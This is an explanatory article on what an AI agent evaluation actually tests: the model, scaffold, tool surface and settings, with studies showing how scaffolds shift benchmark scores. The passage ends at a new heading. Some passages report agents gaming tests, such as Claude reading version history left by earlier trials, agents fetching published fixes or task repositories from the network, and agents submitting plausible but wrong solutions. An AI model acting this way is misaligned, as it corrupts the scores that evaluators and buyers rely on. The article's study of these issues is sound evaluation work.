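# What is being tested when an AI agent is evaluated: model, scaffold, tools, settings and configuration hashes

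## The parts of an agent and the boundary of the tested system

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. The model takes in text and produces text. The software controls what text the model receives, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a program) and eventually ends the work. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are widely used programming agents. Other agents handle customer support, do research or operate ordinary desktop software.

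Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Leaderboards usually list the results under the model's name, a habit from older tests in which a script compared a model's answers with a key and the system contained little besides the model. An agent has many other parts, and a change to the surrounding software alone can change the score even if the model stays the same. Anyone who wants to compare two results, repeat one, or use one to choose a product therefore needs to know what the tested system consisted of. One way to identify the system is a configuration hash, a short digest computed from a list of its parts and their versions.

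### One repair, step by step

A programmer might ask an agent to fix a date-conversion function in a code repository because one of the function's tests fails on leap years. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI handles requests like this.

The scaffold, the software around the model, first builds the context, which is all the text the model will receive. In Codex CLI, the context includes general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and what network access it has, guidance on when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the programmer's configuration files, and the current folder and command shell. The programmer's one-sentence request about the date function comes last.

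The model's response is either a message for the user or a tool call. At this stage it is probably a tool call, a structured request to run the test suite. The model cannot run anything itself. It has no loop and no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). So the scaffold parses the request, applies any approval rules in force, runs the command, appends the request and its output to the context, and calls the model again with the longer context. The context now contains the failure message, and the model requests the source file. On later passes it requests an edit and another test run.

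Codex CLI resends the whole history on every call, so the text keeps growing towards the context window, the maximum amount a model can process in one call. When the history passes a set threshold, the scaffold compacts it into a shorter version. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, such as a note that leap years now work. A scaffold can also end the loop early by limiting steps or time.

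*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle as a feedback system. At step t the agent has a state sₜ, which holds the context window and any persistent memory. The scaffold builds a context c(sₜ) from this state. The model, represented as a probability distribution π over possible actions, produces an action aₜ ∼ π(· | c(sₜ)). The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffold computes the next state sₜ₊₁ from sₜ, aₜ and oₜ. The model chooses only aₜ and has access only to c(sₜ), not to sₜ itself. If the scaffold truncates the test output just before the line about the leap year, the model has to request the output again or guess.

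A description of this agent has to cover four things. The *model* is a stated version of the trained network. The *scaffold* is the software that builds the model's context, runs its tool calls, and handles retries, checks and stopping. The *tool surface* is every action the agent can take, including the associated names, descriptions, input formats, permissions and network access. In Codex CLI it can include a shell, a planning tool, web search and whatever the user attaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. *Settings* are values that change behaviour without changing code, such as reasoning effort, sampling randomness, step limits and token budgets. A *configuration* is the full record of all four.

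These parts are harder to separate in practice than the definitions suggest, and product names add to the confusion. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a study of agents that look for flaws in blockchain programs, has to point out that GPT-5.3-Codex is a model while Codex CLI is a scaffold. According to Bolin, Codex CLI carries different base instructions for different models, so a tester who changes the model and keeps the other defaults also changes part of the text that the scaffold supplies. Bolin also reports that OpenAI's server, rather than the program on the user's machine, sets the order of the first items in the prompt and supplies the system message, so some of the context is built on the provider's side.

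### The testing side, and the word "harness"

Suppose the date repair is an item in a benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms for the parts this adds. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. The transcript is the complete record of the trial. The outcome is the final state of the environment, which may contradict the agent's closing message, as when the agent reports that it repaired a function but the test still fails. A grader is the logic that scores the result. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects, grades by running tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked. When the task is a conversation, such as a refund request, evaluators often use a second language model to simulate the user.

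Tasks, environment, simulated users and graders together form the *evaluation apparatus*, which is used to test the agent but is not part of it. The evaluator supplies the repository during the test, and the customer's own repository replaces it after deployment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the initial state of the environment as part of an agent's input, along with the task description and the tool interfaces. It gives the example of a task description that omits a file path the grader later expects, so the score measures whether the agent guesses the path.

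Much of the literature uses the word "harness" for both sides of this division. Anthropic separates the "evaluation harness", which runs tasks and grades outputs, from the "agent harness (or scaffold)", which enables a model to act. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey preprint, divides harnesses into three families, of which benchmark harnesses fix things such as prompt templates, answer parsers and metrics. In a narrower usage, the scaffold is what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and the harness is the loop that executes it. Hugging Face compiled its glossary after one of the writers heard many explanations of the two words at a machine-learning conference and found that they did not agree.

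Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, reject the narrower distinction, arguing that the two phases do not stay separate because agents reassemble their instructions and tool lists while they run. That seems right for testing, since both phases affect the same score. From here on, "scaffold" means the whole software layer around the model, and "evaluation apparatus" means whatever administers and grades the test.

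### The deployable unit

The *deployable unit* is the configured system that a test score applies to and that someone could put into use without changes. For the date repair, it is one model version in one release of the scaffold, with a particular tool surface and settings.

The field has no settled name for the unit being tested. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, use "test article", a general testing term for whatever is undergoing evaluation. Gertler and colleagues refer to the model–harness pairing, and *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* counts configurations. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, uses the broader term "evaluation configuration", which covers the benchmark and its variant as well as the model, scaffold, tools and budgets. Under that definition, a new benchmark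 makes a new unit even when the deployable unit is unchanged.

Official guidance has not yet closed the gap. In January 2026, NIST, the United States standards agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance covering both language models and agent systems. It also invited suggestions for terms that the field should standardise. A best-practice document from an international evaluation network, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations because they raise further questions, such as scaffold design and sandbox configuration, and it refers readers elsewhere for those.

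### Eight components of the scaffold

Gertler and colleagues give the most detailed account of what the unit contains besides the model. They divide the harness into eight functional components, keeping a component only if it recurs across systems, corresponds to a separable mechanism or failure boundary, and could plausibly change capability, safety, auditability or cost. They illustrate the scheme with a browser-based research agent; the right-hand column below applies it to the date repair instead.

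| Component | What it controls | In the date repair |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides the task, orders its actions and stops | Reproduce the failure, read the code, edit, rerun the tests |
| Context and memory | What information reaches the model and what persists across turns or sessions | The error message, the source file, notes from earlier work |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how model output becomes an action | Shell commands and file edits |
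| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | A project rule against editing tests |
| Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, network, processes and the host machine | Write access to the repository folder only |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, need approval or are off limits | Reading is automatic; deleting needs approval |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on output, and records for diagnosis | A full test run before the closing message; a command log |
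| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and timeouts | A time limit on a test run that hangs |

The main reason for listing similar parts separately is the requirement of a separable failure boundary, meaning that one part can fail while the other still works. Sandboxing and permissions both restrict actions, but an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it had no authority to delete, and a strict approval policy cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Operational knowledge and context both supply the model with information, but an agent can have correct procedures and a stale page in its context, or the reverse. If a vendor reports a single "security layer", a buyer cannot tell whether the product is open to sandboxing failures or permission failures.

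"Verification" in the table is easy to confuse with grading, especially in a coding task, where both may run the same tests. When the scaffold runs tests before finishing, that run is part of the agent, because it would also happen in a customer's repository. The grader's run happens only in the evaluation.

The scheme leaves out the model's weights and training data, and the target environment, which here is the code under repair. It is broader than "scaffold" as a record entry would use the word, because it includes the tool surface and some of the settings. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, uses a coarser division, describing what common agent products share as a tool surface and a control loop. Gertler and colleagues say that their evidence comes from coding agents and that wider use of the scheme is a hypothesis. They would revise the grouping if an important control did not fit,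 independent researchers could not apply the grouping consistently, two components proved indistinguishable in practice, or a smaller set of components gave the same coverage more clearly.

### Three cases at the boundary

The boundary of the tested system depends on what the tester wants to claim about the agent in use, so a list of components is not enough to set it. Reasonable people could put some parts on either side.

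Memory makes the boundary of the tested system harder to draw. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may already know from last week where the date functions are. Gertler and colleagues place this retained state inside the harness. Anthropic advises evaluators to start every trial from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials. But a clean start also removes the memory that an agent in long use would have. Richard and colleagues write that an agent which retains state is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody declares a change. One workable approach is to count the memory mechanism as part of the scaffold and record its contents at the start of each trial as an initial condition. A score obtained with an empty memory then applies to a newly deployed agent.

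It is harder to decide whether a sandbox's network rules are part of the agent. If they block the internet, the agent cannot look up a date library's documentation. Gertler and colleagues treat sandboxing as integral to the harness because different sandboxes produce different capabilities and failures. *AgentCompass* (2026), an evaluation framework, specifies the execution environment separately from the harness, which would more naturally put the rules outside the agent. Bolin's description of Codex CLI supports putting them inside. The scaffold writes the state of network access into the model's context, so changing a rule changes the model's input as well as what it can access. The rules may also cover less than their name suggests, because the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell, and tools attached through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

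Evaluators sometimes deliberately change an agent's tools. *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve with experience, switches off web search and page fetching for one group of tasks and provides a search tool over a fixed collection of documents. This lets the experimenters control the evidence available to the agent, but it also gives the tested agent a different tool surface from the one its developers ship. That is a reason to count network access as part of the tool surface and report it with the score.

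A rule that deletions need approval is software and belongs to the configuration, but the approver is a person whose decisions may vary with workload and mood. Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels, the model, the agent and the deployed system, and only the deployed system includes operators and their organisation. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for qualifying business agents, treats the oversight policy as one of the things to select and test, and reports reliability, oversight and cost together for a given "deployment operating point". When a benchmark runs overnight with no person available, the tester must approve everything automatically, refuse everything or simulate an approver. If everything is approved automatically, the score describes an agent without the approval safeguard. It seems best to include the approval rule in the tested unit and leave the approver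 out, provided the tester states what replaced the person.

### What a score is a fact about

Suppose the date-fixing agent solves 60 of 100 similar tasks. Its score can be written as B(M, H), where M is the model and H is the scaffold with its tools and settings. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read such a score in three incompatible ways. They treat it as a property of the model when they compare models across papers, as a sign of progress on the benchmark when they track the field, and as a property of the agent when they decide what to deploy. The *object of measurement* is what the score is meant to describe, and the same score of 60 can be used as evidence about different objects.

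Zhang and colleagues hold that a benchmark score is well defined only as a property of the agent. Drawing a conclusion about M from B(M, H) requires some reason to think that H did not matter or that it affected all the compared models alike. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this an identification problem, because two models' scores may differ due to capability, how well each model suits the harness, or drift in the environment. Claims about progress over time have the same problem. If the best score on the benchmark rises from 60 to 70 within a year, the new entry probably has both a newer model and a newer scaffold, and we cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed to the gain.

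The position is a little too strict as stated. Even reading a result as a property of the agent is valid only for these tasks under these budgets. A claim about the model becomes well defined once it is limited to a named scaffold. For example, Zhang and colleagues accept a ranking of models under H* as valid, though the ranking may not hold under a different scaffold.

Evaluators choose the set-up to fit the claim. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the frontier can do. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations asks evaluators to label a comparison between separately optimised set-ups as a system-to-system comparison, and to call a comparison "controlled" only if it uses a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. *Claw-Eval* avoids product scaffolds and runs every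 model in identical code, because a product's score also reflects the vendor's engineering and nobody can reproduce it after the next update. A company about to buy that product needs a score that includes the vendor's engineering, because that is part of what it is paying for.

El Filali and Bedar attribute much of the confusion over benchmarks to people mixing up their purposes. Builders rerun a test after a change mainly to check whether anything broke, so the absolute score hardly matters to them. Users consult rankings to pick a model. Researchers use benchmarks to judge where the field stands on more abstract abilities, such as reasoning. El Filali and Bedar consider this the most fragile use, because no widely accepted framework defines such abilities even in humans.

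## How the scaffold changes what a fixed model achieves

If changing the scaffold barely changed the score, B(M, H) would effectively measure the model alone. Researchers test this by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, and their results range from no detectable difference to a gap of 39 points. The results disagree partly because the experiments differ. Some compare a bare scaffold with an elaborate one, while others compare finished products. Few repeat the same combination of model and scaffold often enough to show how much its score varies between runs.

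### How each step can lose a task

The way a scaffold builds the context limits what a model can achieve. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests how well agents comply with banking conduct rules, using four models, five scaffolds and 156 cases per combination. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, but 82.1% in one where it could reach the policy only by searching. The search scaffold also did significantly worse than a plain pipeline, so the missing reviewer cannot explain the whole drop. Another reason may be that agents don't search for rules they don't know exist.

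The scaffold then has to turn the model's output into an action, which can fail when a response is long. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three programming scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, each of which caps the length of a single response. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code's cap cut off responses in 52 trials, and Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, so a cut-off response ended 34 of its trials, and 33 of those failed. With a higher cap on the affected tasks, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 trials, up from 86. This is consistent with the cap causing some of the failures, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

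Error handling matters when the model requests something impossible. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B in the open-source scaffold Goose for *Harness-Bench*, a benchmark of business and software tasks. The model requested a nonexistent tool 69 times, nearly always one for reading files. Goose lets models read files through the command shell, which other models switched to but Qwen often did not. Most errors do less damage. In the larger sample of general tasks, a recovery followed about 90% of tool errors.

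As the history grows, the scaffold has to shorten it, and it can remove text the model still needs. In 38 of the 237 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the scaffold Nanobot replaced a tool result with a notice about compaction before the model had seen the result. In one repair task, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and did not write its first change until request 46. mini-SWE-agent does not shorten the history and stops when the context window overflows, which ended 11 of 45 hard trials with Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's test. The other two scaffolds also failed most of those tasks, so the overflow often happened in runs that were already failing.

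A check before finishing helps only if it compares the work with the request. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to collect documents from participants, one of whom had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna in the scaffold Hermes downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. Its final check covered only the files it had selected, and they all passed. In another scaffold, Goose, the same model kept both documents.

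Finally, the scaffold's stopping rules affect what a stuck agent submits. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) sorted the failures of three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. In OpenHands-SDK, agents submitted plausible but wrong solutions six times with one model and eight times with another. Vats and Golev found no such cases in Goose or OpenCode, where agents more often stopped without a solution. They regard these patterns as characteristic of the scaffold and largely independent of the model. Their counts only partly support this, because agents in Goose hit the turn limit once with Qwen 3.6 Plus but eight times with MiniMax M2.5.

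### The agent as a feedback loop

Zhang and colleagues offer a general explanation for these failures. They start from the loop described earlier, in which the model receives only c(s) and not the full state s. On its own, the model is what control engineers call an open-loop device, one that acts without measuring its own effect, like a heater without a thermostat. The scaffold closes the loop by feeding results back, so they treat it as the controller of the whole system.

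They describe the controller's work with three quantities. *Stability* means that the agent does not, on average, move away from its goal. Let V(sₜ) = d(sₜ, Ω*) be the distance from the current state to Ω*, the set of states in which the task is complete. A run is stable when E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ) at every step. *Context drift*, δₜ = D_KL(pₜ ‖ p₀), measures how far the content of the context at step t has diverged from its content at the start. It rises when, for example, old logs displace the original request. *Control lag*, τ = t_c − t_d, is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and corrective information reaching the model. In the date repair, a lag of five steps could mean five more edits that rely on a test run that had crashed.

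Zhang and colleagues argue that all three belong to the scaffold. They say that upgrading the model reduces mistakes but does not improve the response to them. This claim is too strong, because every model in the Goose runs had the same tools and error handling, and some recovered where Qwen3.8-27B did not. The definition of drift also has a weakness. A healthy run moves away from its starting text whenever the agent opens a new file, so a high δ does not necessarily indicate trouble.

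Their experiment measures the size of the scaffold effect but not the three quantities. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per combination. The bare scaffold had no retries, context compression or checks. The improved one added compression, retrieval of relevant material and structured retries. The full one also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. From bare to full, GLM-5.1 rose from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 63.5%, and Kimi K2.6 from 52.0% to 60.5%. Within any one scaffold, the gap between the highest and lowest model scores was only 2.5 to 5 points.

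So a scaffold can matter more than the choice of model, but the study's design makes that result more likely. Zhang and colleagues chose scaffolds that differ a great deal and, because their thesis concerns comparable models, models with nearly equal standings on a coding leaderboard. Choosing between finished products is more like moving from the improved scaffold to the full one, which added 9 points for GLM-5.1 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

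Zhang and colleagues also cite gaps from public leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists even wider gaps. They acknowledge that different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so we can't tell from the scores which part of a scaffold caused the gaps.

### Tight context

On the feedback account, a scaffold's handling of old material should matter most when the history no longer fits in the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested this with two configurations of one scaffold, Yuj. The control sent the whole conversation on every call and stopped when the conversation outgrew the window, even if the repair was incomplete. The treatment kept a full record elsewhere but shortened older tool results in the model's view once the prompt had filled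 half the window, always leaving the newest four intact. It also prompted the model to change approach when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading without editing, and it guarded against a few predictable command problems.

Both configurations ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 480 seconds per attempt. Lewis repeated the comparison at three window sizes, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

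| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

The same pattern appeared on 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The treatment raised the number of complete solutions from 31 to 72 in a 49,152-token window but made no detectable difference in the largest window (101 against 99). Three other models gained in the smallest window on the 169 tasks. Devstral rose from 22 solutions to 53 and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. Nemotron's rise from 16 to 25 was less certain (p = 0.064).

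This is good evidence that context pressure can produce a large scaffold effect, though the control was a weak baseline. Part of the gain came from doing more work. The treatment kept going after the control had run out of context, so it made 6,517 model calls at the smallest window against the control's 3,280, and used 4.6 hours of solver time against 1.3. The treatment also combines several changes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shortening from that of the reminders. Lewis ran each configuration once per task and so couldn't measure how much results would vary between runs. Tasks from the same repository may also resemble each other. After Lewis grouped the results by repository and corrected for multiple tests, the rise in complete solutions on SWE-bench Verified was no longer significant, although the rise in partial repairs still was.

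A third benchmark, FeatureBench, complicates the link with window size. Even with a window of 262,144 tokens, the average share of required tests that the agent repaired rose from 23.9% to 30.7% under the treatment, though both configurations completely solved five tasks. But the two results came from different stages of the software's development, so the treatment may not be the only difference between them.

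### Seven scaffolds on everyday work

Harness-Bench is the broadest of these comparisons. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, including policy reviews and database recovery. Each task has several modules with fixed weights. A module's weight counts toward the score only if all its checks pass, and breaking a safety rule reduces the task's score to zero. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, where it kept requesting missing tools.

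Two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, account for much of the spread. Pooled over all models, they scored 62.0 and 59.7, while the other five scored between 65.3 and 66.3. Leaving those two out reduces the gap for Qwen3.8-27B to 6.8 points and the gap for Gemma-4-31B to less than one. It does not reduce the gap for Kimi-K3, which scored 9.5 points lower in Claude Code than in OpenCode. A buyer who avoids a clearly bad match may therefore gain little from choosing among the remaining scaffolds for some models, and a good deal for others.

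Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). But a model can have similar average scores in two scaffolds and still finish more tasks in one of them, which matters to someone who needs finished work. GLM-5.3 completed every module in 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, although its average scores in the two were less than two points apart.

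Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance contributes to all these gaps. One of their analyses estimates the benefit of matching scaffolds to models more reliably than the gap between the highest and lowest of seven scores does. They chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one shared scaffold for all models, matching raised the rate of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score almost unchanged.

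Other programming studies also report wide ranges. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of code for video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solves between 26.4% and 44.4% of tasks, depending on which of three scaffolds it runs in. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports pass rates from 19% to 45% for seven models in three scaffolds. With one of the scaffolds, Terminus2, the rates range from 29% to 43%, so the lowest and highest rates overall come from the other two.

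Settings can unintentionally add to the performance gaps between scaffolds. *GameLogicBench* uses high reasoning effort throughout, but *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and scaffolds suit each other, warns that the same effort label may correspond to different thinking budgets in different scaffolds. Part of an apparent scaffold effect may therefore come from differences in how much computation the model received.

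### When the scaffold does the work itself

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a scaffold for their benchmark, ComtradeBench, that left the model almost nothing to do. The task is to download trade records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and total rows, and submit the cleaned records. The original scaffold handled the retries, paging, cleaning and submission. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

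The researchers then gave these jobs to the model and compared its submissions with the true records. Seven models attempted a task with duplicated rows five times each, and all seven produced perfect data in the original scaffold. When they had to do the jobs themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in an intermediate set-up where the scaffold still wrote the final file, but submitted an empty dataset when it had to write out the whole cleaned set itself. A score of zero therefore does not necessarily mean poor judgment.

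Purpose-built scaffolds can have large effects partly because they may already solve the hard part of a task, in which case a weak model can match a strong one. A generalist scaffold leaves more of the task to the model, so differences between models reappear. ComtradeBench is an extreme case in a narrow field, but any scaffold that retries failed commands or finds the relevant files for the model has the same effect to a lesser degree.

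Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also ran τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a simulated user. Three models each attempted 15 tasks once in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, which differ in how they prompt the model to act. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, and changed how the models ranked. But noise from a single trial is about as large as that spread, and no difference was statistically significant, so they present the numbers only as estimates. The results don't establish a firm ranking, and by themselves are weak evidence that the scaffold affected scores.

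### Studies that find little difference

Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same setup, a question most scaffold comparisons leave open. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed, and counted how many tasks flipped between pass and fail. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the median rerun flipped 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

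Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test of that size detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, so they ran four of the models on 445 more tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the 90% interval for the difference in pass rate lay within 5 points of zero. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, but their pass rates differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

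One of their results shows that a single run can mislead. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which on its own would suggest a scaffold effect because the difference was significant by the usual test. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

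Liu and Han find exceptions to the small average effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably in part because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the other 445. So the effect can be larger for a particular model than the average, and a large effect on one set of tasks may not appear on another.

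Vats and Golev reach a similar conclusion about pass rates from a smaller test. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds with largely identical instructions, trying 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once per combination of model and scaffold. For the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points. The largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, which is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. The failure counts and headline pass rates are also inconsistent by up to two solved tasks per combination, or 4 points, which is a lot in a comparison this close.

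Vats and Golev also found that OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus, while Goose used about 28,000, a ratio of roughly 40. They consider the ratio robust because both scaffolds report totals, but the Goose total looks implausibly low. It works out to about 750 tokens per turn over all 50 attempts, which averaged 18 turns each, and that is very little for an agent that resends its history on each call. Yao and colleagues counted stored input for every scaffold and found a much smaller difference between the same two products, with 249,000 tokens per task in Goose and 331,000 in OpenCode. Different models and tasks could explain some of this contrast, but differences in how tokens were counted probably explain a large part of the factor of 40.

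Liu and Han calculated the token cost of each run using one price list per model. How much the scaffold changed the cost depended on the model. For two models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest on at least one set of tasks. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of a widely used programming benchmark, likewise reports that the scaffold affects cost more than it affects accuracy for open-weight models. However, a scaffold has little room to raise accuracy on this benchmark, since nine of the eleven systems listed solve more than 92% of its tasks.

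A scaffold that helps difficult runs succeed would have a clearer effect where more runs fail. However, difficulty alone does not create a scaffold effect. Even on the hardest tasks, Liu and Han's scaffold swaps changed no more outcomes than reruns did.

### What separates the large effects from the small ones

Some large score gaps come from a poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the scores of five scaffolds using the same model spanned 27.4 points. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. The lower score reflects an incomplete installation that nobody would choose to deploy. Liu and Han ran finished products through a single testing system, which may be why they saw smaller differences.

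Network access can also distort a comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs, 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Dan and colleagues found that 25 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs downloaded the task's own repository while the network was open. When the network is open, a scaffold with a convenient web tool can score higher because it makes the answer easier to find. Blocking the network removes this advantage, but Lewis blocked it too and still found a large gap between scaffolds in the smallest context window.

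The scaffold's effect also depends on the model, in ways that the model's general strength does not fully explain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performed steadily across scaffolds on Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, and *The Harness Is the Model* finds no scaffold effect for it on the banking cases (p = 0.92). Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed an effect on the same cases (p = 0.003). The direct test of whether the effect differs between models was less conclusive (p = 0.07), so the contrast may be weaker than the separate results suggest.

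Training may explain some of these differences. Developers can train a model on recorded runs from a particular scaffold, and the model may then learn that scaffold's tool names, output format and routines along with the underlying skill. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues on DCAS, a method for training models to plan across different scaffolds. In that work, models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. Testing such a model in a different scaffold partly measures how well the routines it learned transfer.

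The evidence is mixed on whether the large vendors' models also perform better in their own vendors' scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in other scaffolds on Liu and Han's hard tasks, and about 2 points better on the larger set, with a 90% interval from roughly 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold, within the range of its results in the other three. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, OpenAI's Codex ranked sixth of seven scaffolds for two GPT-5.6 models and fifth for another. Vendors may train their models in many scaffolds, which would weaken any advantage from using their own, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

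Yao and colleagues also cite AgencyBench, which found that proprietary models perform best in their makers' own agent software. The type of work may explain part of the conflict. On the 26 Harness-Bench tasks that involve images or other media, Codex came first for two of the three GPT-5.6 models, though one of those leads was only 0.4 points, and 26 tasks attempted once each are too few to be conclusive.

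## How the tool surface changes the agent

The scaffolds in these comparisons came with different tools, so part of the apparent scaffold effect may come from the tools. Goose, for example, had no file-reading tool, and Qwen3.8-27B kept requesting one. Measuring how much tools matter requires changing them while keeping the model and the rest of the scaffold fixed. Several well-known results about tools come from comparisons that also changed other things.

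### What a tool consists of

To use a tool, a model needs a definition that gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and an argument schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. In MCP, according to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026), the tool server supplies these definitions, and the scaffold's side selects the program that will carry out a call only after the model makes the call. For instance, GitHub's MCP server has a create_repository tool that accepts a name and an optional field that makes the repository private.

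The wording of a tool's error messages also affects what the agent does, because the model uses them to choose its next step. The model can respond to "name already taken" by trying another name, but "request failed" doesn't identify the problem.

The model sees a tool's definition but not the code that handles the call, the remote service often behind it, the credentials for that service, or the permissions attached to the account. Two agents can both list create_repository and differ in all of these, as well as in the tool's description, schema and error text. The call doesn't reveal these differences. Kim and Kang point out that an ordinary MCP call contains only the tool's name and arguments, and that the version number MCP negotiates identifies the communication protocol, not the tool's code.

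Even rewording a tool's description can change an agent's behaviour. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analyses 10,831 MCP servers and tests how description quality affects which tool a model selects. Accuracy and a clear account of the tool's function mattered most when the request was vague, and completeness mattered more when the request was specific. Where several servers offered the same function, a description that met the study's standard raised a server's chance of selection by up to 260%. This result concerns only selection, and an agent that picks a different but equivalent tool may still finish the task equally well.

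### Tool servers compared with the command line

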